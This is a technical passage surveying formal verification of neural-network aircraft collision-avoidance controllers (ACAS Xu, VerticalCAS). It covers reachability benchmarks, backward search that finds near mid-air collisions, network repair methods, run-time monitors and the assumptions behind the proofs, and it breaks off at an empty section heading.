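The benchmark gives the pilot up to three accelerations to choose from each second. None of the tools followed all the choices. They fixed a rule for the whole run, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer, which makes eight cases:

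| Acceleration rule | Descent rate (ft/s) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 19.5 | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Middle | 22.5 | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Middle | 25.5 | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Middle | 28.5 | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Closer | 19.5 | Verified | Verified | Not attempted |
| Closer | 22.5 | Violated | Violated | Not attempted |
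| Closer | 25.5 | Violated | Violated | Not attempted |
| Closer | 28.5 | Violated | Violated | Not attempted |

CORA took less than a quarter of a second for each case, CROWN-Reach less than 0.4 seconds, and JuliaReach 0.02 seconds at most. The fourth tool, immrax, has no reported result for this benchmark. The CORA and JuliaReach teams had to write special code for the benchmark because their tools do not support switching between several networks.

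The five violations provide very little information about the networks, because in four of them no controller could have passed. Suppose the ownship is 129 ft above the intruder, descending at 28.5 ft/s, and accelerates upward at $g/3$ (10.7 ft/s²), the strongest acceleration in the benchmark. After one second it is 105.9 ft above the intruder and still descending at 17.8 ft/s, and after two seconds it is 93.5 ft above. If it starts at 25.5 ft/s instead, it is 99.5 ft above after two seconds. In the remaining case, a controller that strengthened its advisory after one second would have kept about 101 ft of separation.

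None of the violations is an NMAC. The run ends 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so they are never close both horizontally and vertically at the same time. The "closer" rule is not a true worst case, because a different acceleration could bring the ownship to a state where the network gives a worse advisory. Each of the three verified cases therefore covers only one way of flying.

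The starting sets of the closed-loop studies differ enormously:

| Study | Networks | Where encounters start | Fixed exactly | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019 | 9 VerticalCAS | All altitude differences up to 3,000 ft, all ownship vertical rates up to 2,500 ft/min | Intruder in level flight | Unlimited |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019 | 40 HorizontalCAS | All positions in sensor range, all headings | Both speeds | Unlimited |
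| Irfan and colleagues, 2020 | 50 ACAS sXu | All positions in range, all headings | Both speeds | Unlimited |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 5 ACAS Xu | Ten rectangles of 10,000 by 400 ft | Speeds and headings | One encounter |
| Sasaki and colleagues, 2026 | 9 small VerticalCAS | 4 ft of altitude difference | Vertical rate, $\tau$, pilot's acceleration rule | 10 seconds |

The cell method is the crudest of these but gives by far the broadest proofs. It can start from the entire state space because its computation depends on the number of cells, not the number of paths through them. Tools that represent sets of states more precisely follow each path separately, which is feasible only from a small set of starting states.

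### Bounding several steps at once

Many closed-loop tools enclose the result of each step in a new set and continue from there, which loses some of the connection between the current state and the starting state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) avoid this in *Closing the Loop* by *unrolling* the encounter, which means making a copy of the network and the flight equations for every time step and joining the copies into one large graph. Bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, can then trace the state at step ten back to the initial state, as it traces a network's output back to its input.

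This requires linear bounds for the flight equations too. The position of a turning vehicle depends on products such as speed times the cosine of the heading. The algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses each such term between two planes over a box of speeds and headings. If the final bound is too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a ReLU, as network verifiers do, or split the range of a state variable at any time step, which also tightens the planes. It chooses the split that it estimates will improve the bound most.

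In tests limited to 96 pieces, splitting the states at intermediate steps produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states. On the standard benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a ReLU. Only seven of one controller's 500 ReLUs were unstable, so nearly all the error came from the flight equations.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks. They counted an instance as solved if the tool proved the property or, where the property is false, computed the reachable set. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight and immrax seven, while CROWN-Reach and two solvers based on mixed-integer programming each solved four. On the benchmark in which one car brakes behind another, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60.4 seconds.

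CORA still produced the tightest final sets on six instances, against two for CLIPPER, and was faster on the benchmarks with turning vehicles. CLIPPER reports each set as an upright box, so the wrapping effect probably explains the difference. The effect matters for turn advisories because the axes rotate with the ownship.

The 12 instances did not include VerticalCAS, and each has a single network whose output steers the vehicle directly. A collision-avoidance system picks the advisory with the best score and then switches to another network, so the unrolled graph would need a separate branch for each advisory the system might choose. With two possible advisories at each step, ten steps could require 1,024 graphs.

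## Working backward from collisions

Forward analysis has to follow every encounter, although almost none end in an NMAC. *Backward reachability* analysis starts from the NMACs and finds the earlier states that lead to them. If the search reaches a state in which an encounter can begin, the path from that state to the NMAC describes an encounter that ends in one. If the search runs out of earlier states without reaching such a state, no encounter ends in an NMAC. In 2022, Bak and Tran applied this method to the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks over the full range of speeds and headings.

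### Reversing the aircraft and the network

The aircraft's motion is easy to reverse. During one second, the ownship turns at a constant rate and the intruder flies straight. If the state $s$ holds the positions and velocity components of both aircraft, following advisory $a$ for one second multiplies $s$ by a fixed matrix, $s' = M_a s$. The matrix has an inverse, so the state one second earlier is $M_a^{-1}s'$. Star sets can be multiplied by a matrix without error, so the program can move a whole set of states back exactly.

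Reversing the network is hard because many inputs produce the same advisory. The inputs for which a network advises "weak right" can form an enormous number of flat-sided regions, one for each on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Bak and Tran avoid reversing the network by dividing the states into cells, rounding each state to the centre of its cell, and running the network forward at those centres.

Jia and Rinard had already rounded the network's inputs, which include distance and bearing. The positions that round to the same distance and bearing form a cell with curved borders. Bak and Tran instead use *state quantization*, which rounds the two position differences, the ownship's heading and both speeds. Their position cells are squares, so the program can cut a star set exactly along the borders.

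Let $S$ be a set of states, $a$ the advisory during the second before the aircraft reached $S$, and $p$ the advisory before that. Since $p$ and $\tau$ determine which network $N_{p,\tau}$ runs, the earlier states are

$$\{\, s : M_a s \in S \ \text{ and }\ N_{p,\tau}(\text{round}(s)) = a \,\}$$

The search computes this set for all five values of $p$:

1. Move $S$ back one second under $a$.
2. For each $p$, run the network at the centre of every cell that the moved set touches.
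3. Keep the part of the set in cells where the network advises $a$. If all the cells qualify, keep the set whole.
4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond the system's range of 60,760 ft, where encounters begin, report a collision. Otherwise repeat from step 1 with each kept part.

For example, suppose that at an NMAC the ownship is 0 to 500 ft east and 0 to 500 ft north of the intruder. The intruder flies east at 1,000 to 1,100 ft/s, the ownship flies north at 100 to 200 ft/s, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second earlier, the ownship was 1,000 to 1,600 ft east of the intruder, and between 200 ft south and 400 ft north of it. This set touches four cells, each 500 ft wide, so the program makes 20 network runs, four for each possible $p$. If the network used after "weak right" advises "clear of conflict" in only three of the cells, the search continues from the parts of the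 set in those three cells. In the fourth cell, the rounded system would have issued a different advisory, so that path to the NMAC doesn't exist.

### The starting pieces and the assumptions

Only the relative positions and headings matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying east. They then cut the NMAC states into pieces:

| Quantity | Range | Step | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
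| Ownship's position | Within 500 ft of the intruder | 500 ft | 4 |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship's heading | All directions | 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Last advisory | Five advisories | – | 5 |
| Vertical motion | Same altitude throughout, or closing | – | 2 |

The product is 1,267,200 pieces, which the program can check independently, so the work is easy to divide among processors. In encounters at the same altitude, $\tau$ is always zero and the controller uses only five networks. In other encounters, $\tau$ falls by one each second until it reaches zero.

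The analysis assumes perfect sensors, exact and instant compliance with advisories, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Under these assumptions, sensor noise can't cause an NMAC. Earlier simulations of the networks included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so an NMAC in those simulations could be due to the noise and not the networks.

The analysis also checks for NMACs only once a second, so it can miss one that happens between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s, for example, cross the 1,000-ft-wide NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds. This weakens a proof of safety, but any counterexample the analysis finds is still valid. The search would often catch a nearly identical encounter that starts a fraction of a second earlier, but the advisories in that encounter come at slightly different moments, so it may end differently. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the starting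 sets to address this.

The search has a second gap when the aircraft start at different altitudes. It checks only the moment they lose vertical separation, but at a relative vertical rate of 1,500 ft/min, they stay within 100 ft of each other vertically for eight seconds.

### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem is that the search is sound, meaning that if it finds no collision from any piece, the rounded system never reaches an NMAC at a checked moment. Suppose the system did reach one. The final state of that encounter lies in one of the pieces. The state one second earlier lies in the set that the program got by moving that piece back, and the network, run at the centre of that state's cell, issued the advisory that the ownship flew. The search therefore kept that state. The same reasoning applies to each earlier second, back to the start of the encounter, where the search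 would have reported a collision.

This proof covers a system that rounds the state before running the network. The original system uses the exact state and can issue a different advisory, especially near a border between two advisories. With cells 250 ft wide, rounding moves the assumed position by up to 177 ft, which can change the bearing of an intruder 1,000 ft away by 10 degrees. Either system can therefore be safe while the other is not.

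Collisions of the rounded system need a separate check for the same reason. For each one, the program picks a point in the middle of the set of starting states and simulates the encounter from there with the original networks and no rounding. If the simulation ends in an NMAC, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise, the program halves one of the cell sizes (position, speed or heading, in turn) and searches again.

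The second theorem is that this refinement ends in either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original. The argument starts from a small ball of initial states that all receive the same advisories and end in an NMAC. Since every $M_a$ is invertible, the ball maps to a set of NMAC states with positive volume. Once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside that set, and tracing it back should lead into the ball.

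The published argument does not cover the possibility that the rounded system might also reach that piece through a different series of advisories, in which case the traced encounter would start somewhere else. This gap does not affect the collisions Bak and Tran report, because they replayed them on the original networks.

### The collisions

The search usually found a collision in under a minute, even with the coarse cells in the table, and the original networks collided as well. The paper traces four collisions second by second. The last column is calculated here from the published starting positions and speeds, using the same flight model:

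| Ownship, intruder (ft/s) | Advisories | Distance at the NMAC | With a different choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 1,113 | Right turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 309 ft | About 2,700 ft if it holds a weak left turn |
| 114, 1,100 | Right turn back into the intruder's path | 254 ft | About 4,260 ft if it flies straight |
| 111, 390 | Left turn for 86 seconds, then strong right | 471 ft | About 700 ft if it continues left |
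| 964, 1,198 | Right turn for the last 70 seconds | 498.5 ft | About 56,000 ft if it flies straight |

All four collisions were avoidable with advisories the networks can issue. In the first, the ownship had 56 seconds after its first alert. A turn in the other direction would have been enough, without the longer range that Bak and Tran suggest might be needed so that the ownship can start turning earlier.

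The second collision is a tail chase. The intruder approaches from behind and to the left. Without the system, it would pass about 4,260 ft from the ownship, and there would be no NMAC. When the intruder is 54,540 ft away, the network advises a weak right turn. The ownship turns almost 90 degrees and crosses in front of the intruder.

The third collision has the most ordinary speeds, about 66 and 231 knots. The ownship turns left until the intruder is almost directly behind it. The bearing then shifts by only 1.3 degrees, from −179.3 to +179.4, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The network's structure doesn't force its scores to agree at the two ends, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran identify the jump as the likely cause. The calculation in the table supports this, since continuing the left turn would have prevented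 the NMAC. A network that received the sine and cosine of the bearing, or $x$ and $y$ coordinates as in HorizontalCAS, would not have this jump.

The fourth collision starts 75 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, and it barely counts as a collision. The distance between the aircraft is 1.5 ft inside the limit and already growing, so the violation lasts less than a hundredth of a second. The outcome is still bad, because on a straight course the aircraft would have been miles apart when they reached the same altitude.

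This case also depends on the networks' nine $\tau$ values. Bak and Tran list them as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, but *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), a follow-up on the same networks, lists 40 instead of 50. The published trace switches networks at 55 and 35 seconds, which are halfway between the neighbouring values if 50 is right. If 40 is right, the run used the wrong network for ten of its 76 steps, and correcting this might eliminate the 1.5 ft margin. The other three collisions aren't affected because they happen at a constant altitude and use only the networks for $\tau = 0$.

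### Speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast ownship. The search found no path from the start of an encounter to an NMAC for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, using cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. It checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

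Few of the unmanned aircraft that ACAS Xu is meant for would fall within this narrow speed range, since 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was already unsafe, and refining the cells led to the collision at 964.1 ft/s. The proof includes encounters with changing altitude, so the doubt about the $\tau$ values applies to it too. Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not work, as the collision with the 390 ft/s intruder shows.

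The method is fast when the speeds are known. The search cleared all 38,400 pieces in 60.6 seconds with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, the speeds used in Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS proof. It ran on 128 virtual processors and so used at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for the forward analysis of smaller networks. However, the forward proof covers the networks without rounding.

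The speed of the backward search might still justify building the rounding into the aircraft, as Jia and Rinard proposed for the network's inputs. Bak and Tran expect a small loss of performance but did not measure it for these networks.

### The same networks in simulation

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds these faults. They started the intruder just outside the system's range, drew the speeds and directions uniformly from the operating range, and kept the ideal assumptions of the proof. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of vertical motion:

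| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated NMAC | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC found backward | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In the encounters with changing altitude, a batch of 1.5 million runs would find no NMAC about 93% of the time, because a collision there needs the right geometry and the right value of $\tau$ at once. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, the simulations also missed collisions with slow intruders. The slowest intruder in a simulated NMAC flew at 927.6 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 390.1 ft/s.

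In the simulated failures, the paper reports average speeds of 997.8 ft/s for the intruder and 133.4 ft/s for the ownship. Its statement that low intruder speeds and high ownship speeds dominate these failures reverses the two.

Sheikhi and Bak later simulated encounters at the same altitude with random speeds, headings and distances. When the intruder flew straight, 0.0008% of runs ended in an NMAC. Constant turning raised that share at least 50-fold, to between 0.041% and 0.060% depending on the turn. So the collisions found with straight-flying intruders are probably a small part of what a search with fewer favourable assumptions would find.

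### What a risk ratio measures

Aviation engineers usually summarise simulation results as a *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. For a 2009 analysis of TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a model of US air traffic. The risk ratio for version 7.1 was 1.59% when both aircraft followed their advisories, so about 16 of every 1,000 NMACs would remain.

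The ACAS Xu networks would look good by this measure. In the simulated same-altitude encounters, the aircraft start about 62,000 ft apart. If neither turned, an NMAC would happen only if the intruder's relative motion pointed within about half a degree of the ownship, which is the case in about 2,600 of every million random starts. With the networks, about 11 in a million ended in an NMAC. The risk ratio is therefore around half a percent, although the simulation's one-second checks make the figure approximate. Networks that fail a proof of safety can thus still prevent more than 99% of the NMACs in a sample.

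A proof cannot provide that number, because it gives a one-in-a-billion encounter the same weight as a common one. Simulation weights each encounter by how often it occurs, and it can include noise and pilot behaviour that have no hard limits. It also measures how much the system disrupts flights, which matters because a system that turned the aircraft constantly might pass a safety proof but would be unusable. In 10 million encounters simulated by Julian and colleagues, the final networks alerted in 65.1%, compared with 67.1% for the table, and reversed an advisory in 3.1%, compared with 2.7%.

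The risk ratio also doesn't distinguish between collisions a system fails to prevent and collisions it causes. Suppose that 1,000 NMACs would happen without a system and 16 happen with it. The ratio is 1.6% whether the system failed to prevent 16 of them or prevented all 1,000 and caused 16 new ones. The tail chase is a collision that the system causes. Bak and Tran use it to argue that a system can score well on this measure and still create new collisions. How much this matters depends on how often a 68-knot aircraft meets an intruder flying at 650 knots, and finding that out requires a model of real traffic.

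### Backward analysis since 2022

No complete backward analysis of the 45 networks in closed loop seems to have followed. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) presents a tool that computes exact reachable sets for ReLU networks, but tests it on only four of the ACAS Xu networks, and only on property 3, which concerns a single run of a network. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged that the available tools could not verify the full system without rounding. They proposed a series of smaller problems, beginning with encounters in which only the starting distance varies.

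*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) advances the general method by computing backward sets without rounding the state. The method writes the network as a mixed-integer program and encloses the nonlinear motion between flat surfaces. For each state variable, an optimiser finds the smallest and largest values from which the next state could lie in the unsafe set. These limits form a box that contains every dangerous earlier state. The method then repeats the calculation inside that box, where its approximations are tighter, until the box stops shrinking noticeably.

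Each backward step takes more computation than a forward one, so FaBRIC combines the two. It follows the system forward from its starting states for most of the time period and backward from the unsafe states for the rest. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last of them does not overlap any of the backward sets. For a car model with 50 steps, FaBRIC takes 47 steps forward and three backward.

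The tests covered a cart, a car and the attitude control of an aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks would be harder because their collisions take 58 to 157 steps to develop and the first box would have to span the whole operating range. As with CLIPPER, the switching between advisories and networks adds to the difficulty.

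## Correcting or overriding unsafe advisories

When a check fails, engineers can retrain the network, calculate a change to its weights, add a layer that corrects its outputs, or check every advisory in flight. The guarantees get stronger roughly in that order. Engineers can also change the policy, as Julian and Kochenderfer did when they limited reversals and reduced the penalty for alerting. Another option is to store table entries that replace the network's wrong advisories, as Christensen and colleagues did with their Safety Nets.

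### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining continues the original training with the counterexamples added. It changes weights that the network also uses for every other state, so it can break advisories that were correct. The retrained network has no safety guarantee until a verifier has checked it, and the verifier may find new counterexamples, which start another round of retraining.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that the rounds of repair always end for linear models and for a single ReLU, if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. They also constructed a network with an unlimited input range for which the rounds can go on forever. It is not known whether repair always ends for ordinary networks with bounded inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks.

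A small example shows why the choice of counterexample matters. A model outputs $\theta - x$, which must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. Each repair picks the smallest $\theta$ that fixes all the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, $x = 1$, the repair sets $\theta = 1$ and is finished. If the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples, they might be 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, and $\theta$ would never get past 1/2.

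Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Using these counterexamples for repair did no visible harm in tests on 34 ACAS Xu cases. Repairs often took more rounds than they did with the worst counterexamples, but each round was so much faster that they usually finished sooner.

*SpecRepair* (2021) describes a typical method. It adds a penalty to the training loss for every counterexample that the network still gets wrong, and doubles the penalty if further training does not fix it. A verifier then checks the result. The paper compares this with three other repair tools on 36 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of three hours per case:

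| Tool | Cases repaired and proved | Median agreement with the original network |
|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – |

The agreement figures come from random states because the original training data are not public. They measure how much the repair changed the network, not how well the repaired network matches the table.

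These success rates are weak evidence about collisions. Property 2 accounts for 33 of the 36 cases and for every success. It requires that "clear of conflict" not score worst when the intruder is distant and slow, and Katz and colleagues had considered its violations acceptable. None of the tools repaired the violation of property 8, which Katz and colleagues had identified as a real disagreement with the table.

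Current verifiers can recheck a retrained network against the ten properties with little computation. Repeating a closed-loop proof takes far more computation, because the verifier's earlier results no longer hold for any network that retraining changed.

### Calculating the smallest change to the last layer

The last layer's structure allows an exact calculation instead of more training. Each score is an offset plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called *features*. Changing the last layer's weights doesn't change the features, so in any given state the scores are linear in those weights.

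Suppose the features in some state are (1, 2) and the highest score wins. "Climb" is the safe advisory, with weights (1, 0) and a score of 1. "Descend" is unsafe, with weights (0, 1) and a score of 2. A repair adds $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to the weights for climbing, and $\delta_3$ and $\delta_4$ to those for descending. Climbing then scores at least as high as descending if

$$1 + \delta_1 + 2\delta_2 \;\ge\; 2 + \delta_3 + 2\delta_4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta_1 + 2\delta_2 - \delta_3 - 2\delta_4 \;\ge\; 1$$

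If no weight may change by more than $t$, the left side of the second inequality can reach at most $6t$, so $t$ must be at least 1/6. Raising both weights for climbing by 1/6 and lowering both weights for descending by 1/6 satisfies the inequality and gives both advisories a score of 1.5. For climbing to score higher, the inequality needs a margin, and a lead of 0.1 requires changing each weight by about 0.183.

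Each violation adds an inequality of this kind. A linear program finds the smallest change that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to this layer can. If we instead minimize the total change, the repair alters a single weight on the second feature by 1/2.

The new weights apply in every state. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the repair in the example shifts the balance from descending towards climbing everywhere, by a third of the sum of the features. In a state with features (2, 2.5), descending is the safe advisory and leads by 0.5. The repair shifts the balance by 1.5, so the network now advises a climb there. Engineers can add this state to the linear program as a second constraint, but the smallest possible change then triples to 1/2. The constraints also protect only the states that the engineers list.

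A finite list can still cover a whole region. Within a flat-sided region where no ReLU switches on or off, the scores are linear in the input. Each point in the region is a weighted average of the region's corners, so one advisory's lead over another at that point is the same weighted average of the leads at the corners. If the safe advisory leads at every corner, it leads throughout the region. Changing the last layer does not move the region's borders, because these depend only on the earlier layers.

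Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to the earlier layers, whose weights do move the borders. They keep two copies of the network. One stays unchanged and determines which ReLUs are on, and the other computes the values. The scores are then linear in the weights of any single layer of the second copy.

They tested the method on the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. Computing the linear regions of such a network is practical only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten flat slices through the five-dimensional region. Property 8 also permits two advisories, and a linear program cannot express "one or the other". At each corner, they therefore required whichever of the two already scored better. Only the last layer had a solution, which took 21 seconds to find:

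| | Repair by linear program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ten slices | Proved | No proof |
| Correct states that the repair broke | 0 of 5,466 | 650 of 5,466 |
| Other counterexamples still wrong | 290 of 5,466 | 216 of 5,466 |

The repaired network still violates property 8, with 290 counterexamples remaining. The proof covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional input space, so a random encounter would almost never fall on one.

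Repairs of this kind can also do far more damage elsewhere. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the same method corrected a small image classifier in the regions around 50 images but lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points. On a larger classifier, the loss was under one point. The paper proposes leaving the original weights unchanged and attaching small extra networks, each active only around the inputs it repairs. This did not reduce accuracy in the tests.

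### Building the requirement into the network

*Abstraction-refinement training* (ART) works on whole regions from the start. For each box of inputs that a property covers, ART computes an upper bound on the worst violation and adds that bound to the training loss. When a bound is too loose, ART halves the box along the input that most influences the bound. If the added loss reaches zero, the bounds prove that the network satisfies the property. However, the added loss may never reach zero.

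Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) report in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that, in their test, ART made all 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks satisfy the nine properties. The networks then agreed with the originals in only 94.4% of random states. ART reduced agreement by about as much in networks that were already safe. ACAS Xu is a favourable case for ART because its networks have only five inputs, whereas in the 2024 study ART reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by more than 85 points.

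Leino and colleagues instead append a correcting layer to the finished network. The layer determines which properties apply in the current state and checks whether the order of the scores satisfies them. If not, it rearranges the scores to comply, keeping the winning advisory if the properties permit. Suppose the highest score wins and property 2 applies, so "clear of conflict" must not score lowest. "Clear of conflict" scores 100, and the other four advisories score 900, 300, 140 and 500. The layer changes the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, so "clear of conflict" is no longer lowest and the same advisory still wins.

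With this layer, all 45 networks satisfy the nine properties in every state, whatever their weights. The layer cannot handle property 1, which limits the size of a score instead of the order of the scores. It adds 0.26 milliseconds per state, which makes a network take up to eight times as long to run. The layer changed no advisory in the 5,000 random test states per network, but only because the sample missed the violations, since property 8 would force a change in some state.

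The layer guarantees only the ten listed properties, which leave out most encounters. It can also interfere with the averaging in ACAS X, because the swapped scores no longer approximate the table's. In the example, the score for "clear of conflict" rises from 100 to 300, which could change the advisory chosen after averaging over several possible states.

*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, a newer layer that shifts the outputs to satisfy linear constraints, which can differ from state to state. In the example with features (1, 2), it would change the scores from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 1.5, as the weight change did, but without affecting other states. Requiring that one of two advisories be selected is not a linear constraint, so engineers would have to choose between the two beforehand.

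Mell and colleagues' VerticalCAS networks go further than either layer because their built-in condition comes from the flight equations rather than a short list of properties.

### Repairing whole encounters

All these methods correct one advisory at a time, but the advisory that leads to an NMAC is often not the last one before it. In the tail chase that Bak and Tran found, the harmful turn began when the intruder was 54,540 ft away.

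Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, developed a repair method, ReachECO, that looks further back. It requires a controller that divides the states into cells and takes one action in each, as a collision-avoidance network does if the system rounds its inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Follow the system forward from all its starting states.
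2. Where a set of states is about to reach danger, look for another action that avoids it.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that can still be followed by safe ones. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the corrections hold together, staying close to the original controller, and resume the forward analysis.

Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always stops. Any controller it returns is safe in the motion model over the time the analysis covered. The procedure can also stop without returning a controller, because two corrections may need different actions in the same cell.

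In a car-following test, ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and the proofs hold for unlimited time. Given the states where a crash is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells, while retraining with a verifier in the loop took 25 seconds and changed 97%. In a test with another car, verification failed even though 1,000 simulations had shown no unsafe behaviour. ReachECO fixed this by changing 39 cells. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, since the forward analysis over-approximates the motion and can raise false alarms.

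The experiments do not include aircraft encounters, which would be hard because the search takes more computation as it goes further back. For the larger car problem, the researchers had to restrict the corrections to full braking in searches of 11 steps or more. The ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found take far more steps than that to develop. In a smaller version of the car problem, knowing where a collision is unavoidable cut the time from 163 seconds to 3, because the search never had to go back more than one step. For climbs and descents, the safeable regions could provide much of that information.

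### Overriding the network in flight

A *run-time monitor*, or *shield*, checks each of the network's advisories before the pilot receives it and replaces any that fails with one that passes. The network is unchanged, and safety no longer depends on its weights.

The check on an advisory can come from a proved control envelope. ModelPlex supplied the formula that Teuber and colleagues verified on the VerticalCAS networks, but it was originally used to build monitors. Suppose both aircraft are level, the intruder is 150 ft above the ownship, and they will lose horizontal separation in ten seconds. Such a monitor would reject "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" and accept a descent at the same rate.

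The monitor needs a safe advisory to substitute. Under the strict condition of Jeannin and colleagues, once the system has issued a safe advisory, it can always keep that one. This doesn't cover the first alert, because "clear of conflict" has no safe region. If the aircraft are level at the same altitude, the safe-region inequality $h < 25\tau - 139$ becomes $25\tau > 139$, so a climb or descent at 1,500 ft/min is safe only while $\tau$ is at least 5.6 seconds. The monitor must end "clear of conflict" before $\tau$ falls below that. Under the looser safeable condition, a monitor could have no suitable follow-up advisory, because no proof guarantees that the fixed list always contains one.

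The monitor must act earlier to allow for late reactions and sensor errors. If the pilot flies level for three seconds before responding, the monitor must act with 8.6 seconds left. An altitude error of up to 50 ft adds two seconds, because the climb takes that long to gain 50 ft. The monitor also needs a bound on this error, because relying on a wrong altitude can make it approve a dangerous advisory or reject a safe one.

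These margins cause extra alerts. As a rough indication of scale, in the comparison of the ACAS X table with the safe regions, a monitor would override even the table in about 2.4% of the grid states under the strict condition, and in at most 0.14% under the safeable one. These percentages do not measure how often overrides would occur in flight, because the grid does not weight states by how often aircraft encounter them.

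### Why verify a network that has a monitor?

If the monitor always has a safe alternative and the aircraft move as the envelope assumes, the monitor guarantees that no NMAC occurs, and verifying the network adds little to that narrow claim. The monitor's formula needs only one proof, which stays valid however often engineers retrain the network.

The system also has to avoid needless alerts. The envelope lists the permitted advisories without ranking them, while the network learned from the table to weigh collision risk against alerts and reversals. Each override loses some of that balance, though a monitor can limit the loss by choosing the permitted advisory that the network scores highest. The network is therefore more useful the less often the monitor intervenes. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares local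 repair with shielding on task performance and on the computing time each adds over a whole run.

Verification can show in advance where a monitor would intervene, because it checks the same formula over the whole input range. For the two VerticalCAS networks that passed the envelope check, a monitor would never override a manoeuvre within the range covered. For the six that failed, the counterexample regions show exactly where it would intervene. Teuber and colleagues suggest using such regions for retraining or for designing a fallback controller. Combining them with a model of real traffic would also give the expected number of interventions per flight hour.

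Testing alone can badly underestimate how often a monitor would override a network. The airship network of Teuber and colleagues never caused a crash in testing, but a monitor would override it in large parts of its input range.

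## What a proof assumes and what aviation regulators ask for

The guarantee for a monitor or a verified network holds only while the encounter fits the model used in the proof. That model specifies what counts as a failure, how the aircraft fly, what data the sensors provide, how many intruders there are, and which speeds and distances can occur. It usually also assumes exact arithmetic, although a flight computer rounds its results. Regulators must decide what evidence to require on each point, and most of their rules for neural networks are still drafts.

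### The property

Most of the closed-loop proofs rule out only NMACs. VerticalCAS has no input for height above the ground, so "descend at least 2,500 ft/min" can count as safe for an ownship 1,000 ft up, even though following it would fly the aircraft into the ground within 24 seconds. A flight system needs a separate rule that blocks such advisories. That rule changes what the pilot hears, so a proof about the whole system has to include it.

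Engineers can also choose the right property but encode it incorrectly. ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, while VerticalCAS selects the one with the highest. Suppose an engineer asks a verifier whether an ACAS Xu network ever gives a dangerous advisory the highest score. The answer "never" would show only that the network never ranks that advisory last. No verifier can detect this mistake, because the query is valid.

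### The aircraft and the pilot

The safe regions assume that the ownship can follow the advisory. A heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude may not be able to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If it reaches only 500 ft/min, it gains 79 ft in ten seconds instead of 211 ft, and an intruder at the ownship's starting altitude is then inside the NMAC zone.

Most of the vertical proofs for networks also assume that the intruder flies level. This assumption fails in the ordinary case where the intruder also carries a collision avoidance system. If both aircraft start at the same altitude and climb at 1,500 ft/min, they stay at the same altitude. Airliners with TCAS avoid this by exchanging messages so that one climbs and the other descends. The operating concept that Christensen and colleagues adopted for their networks assumes no such coordination.

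### Why no proof covers every intruder

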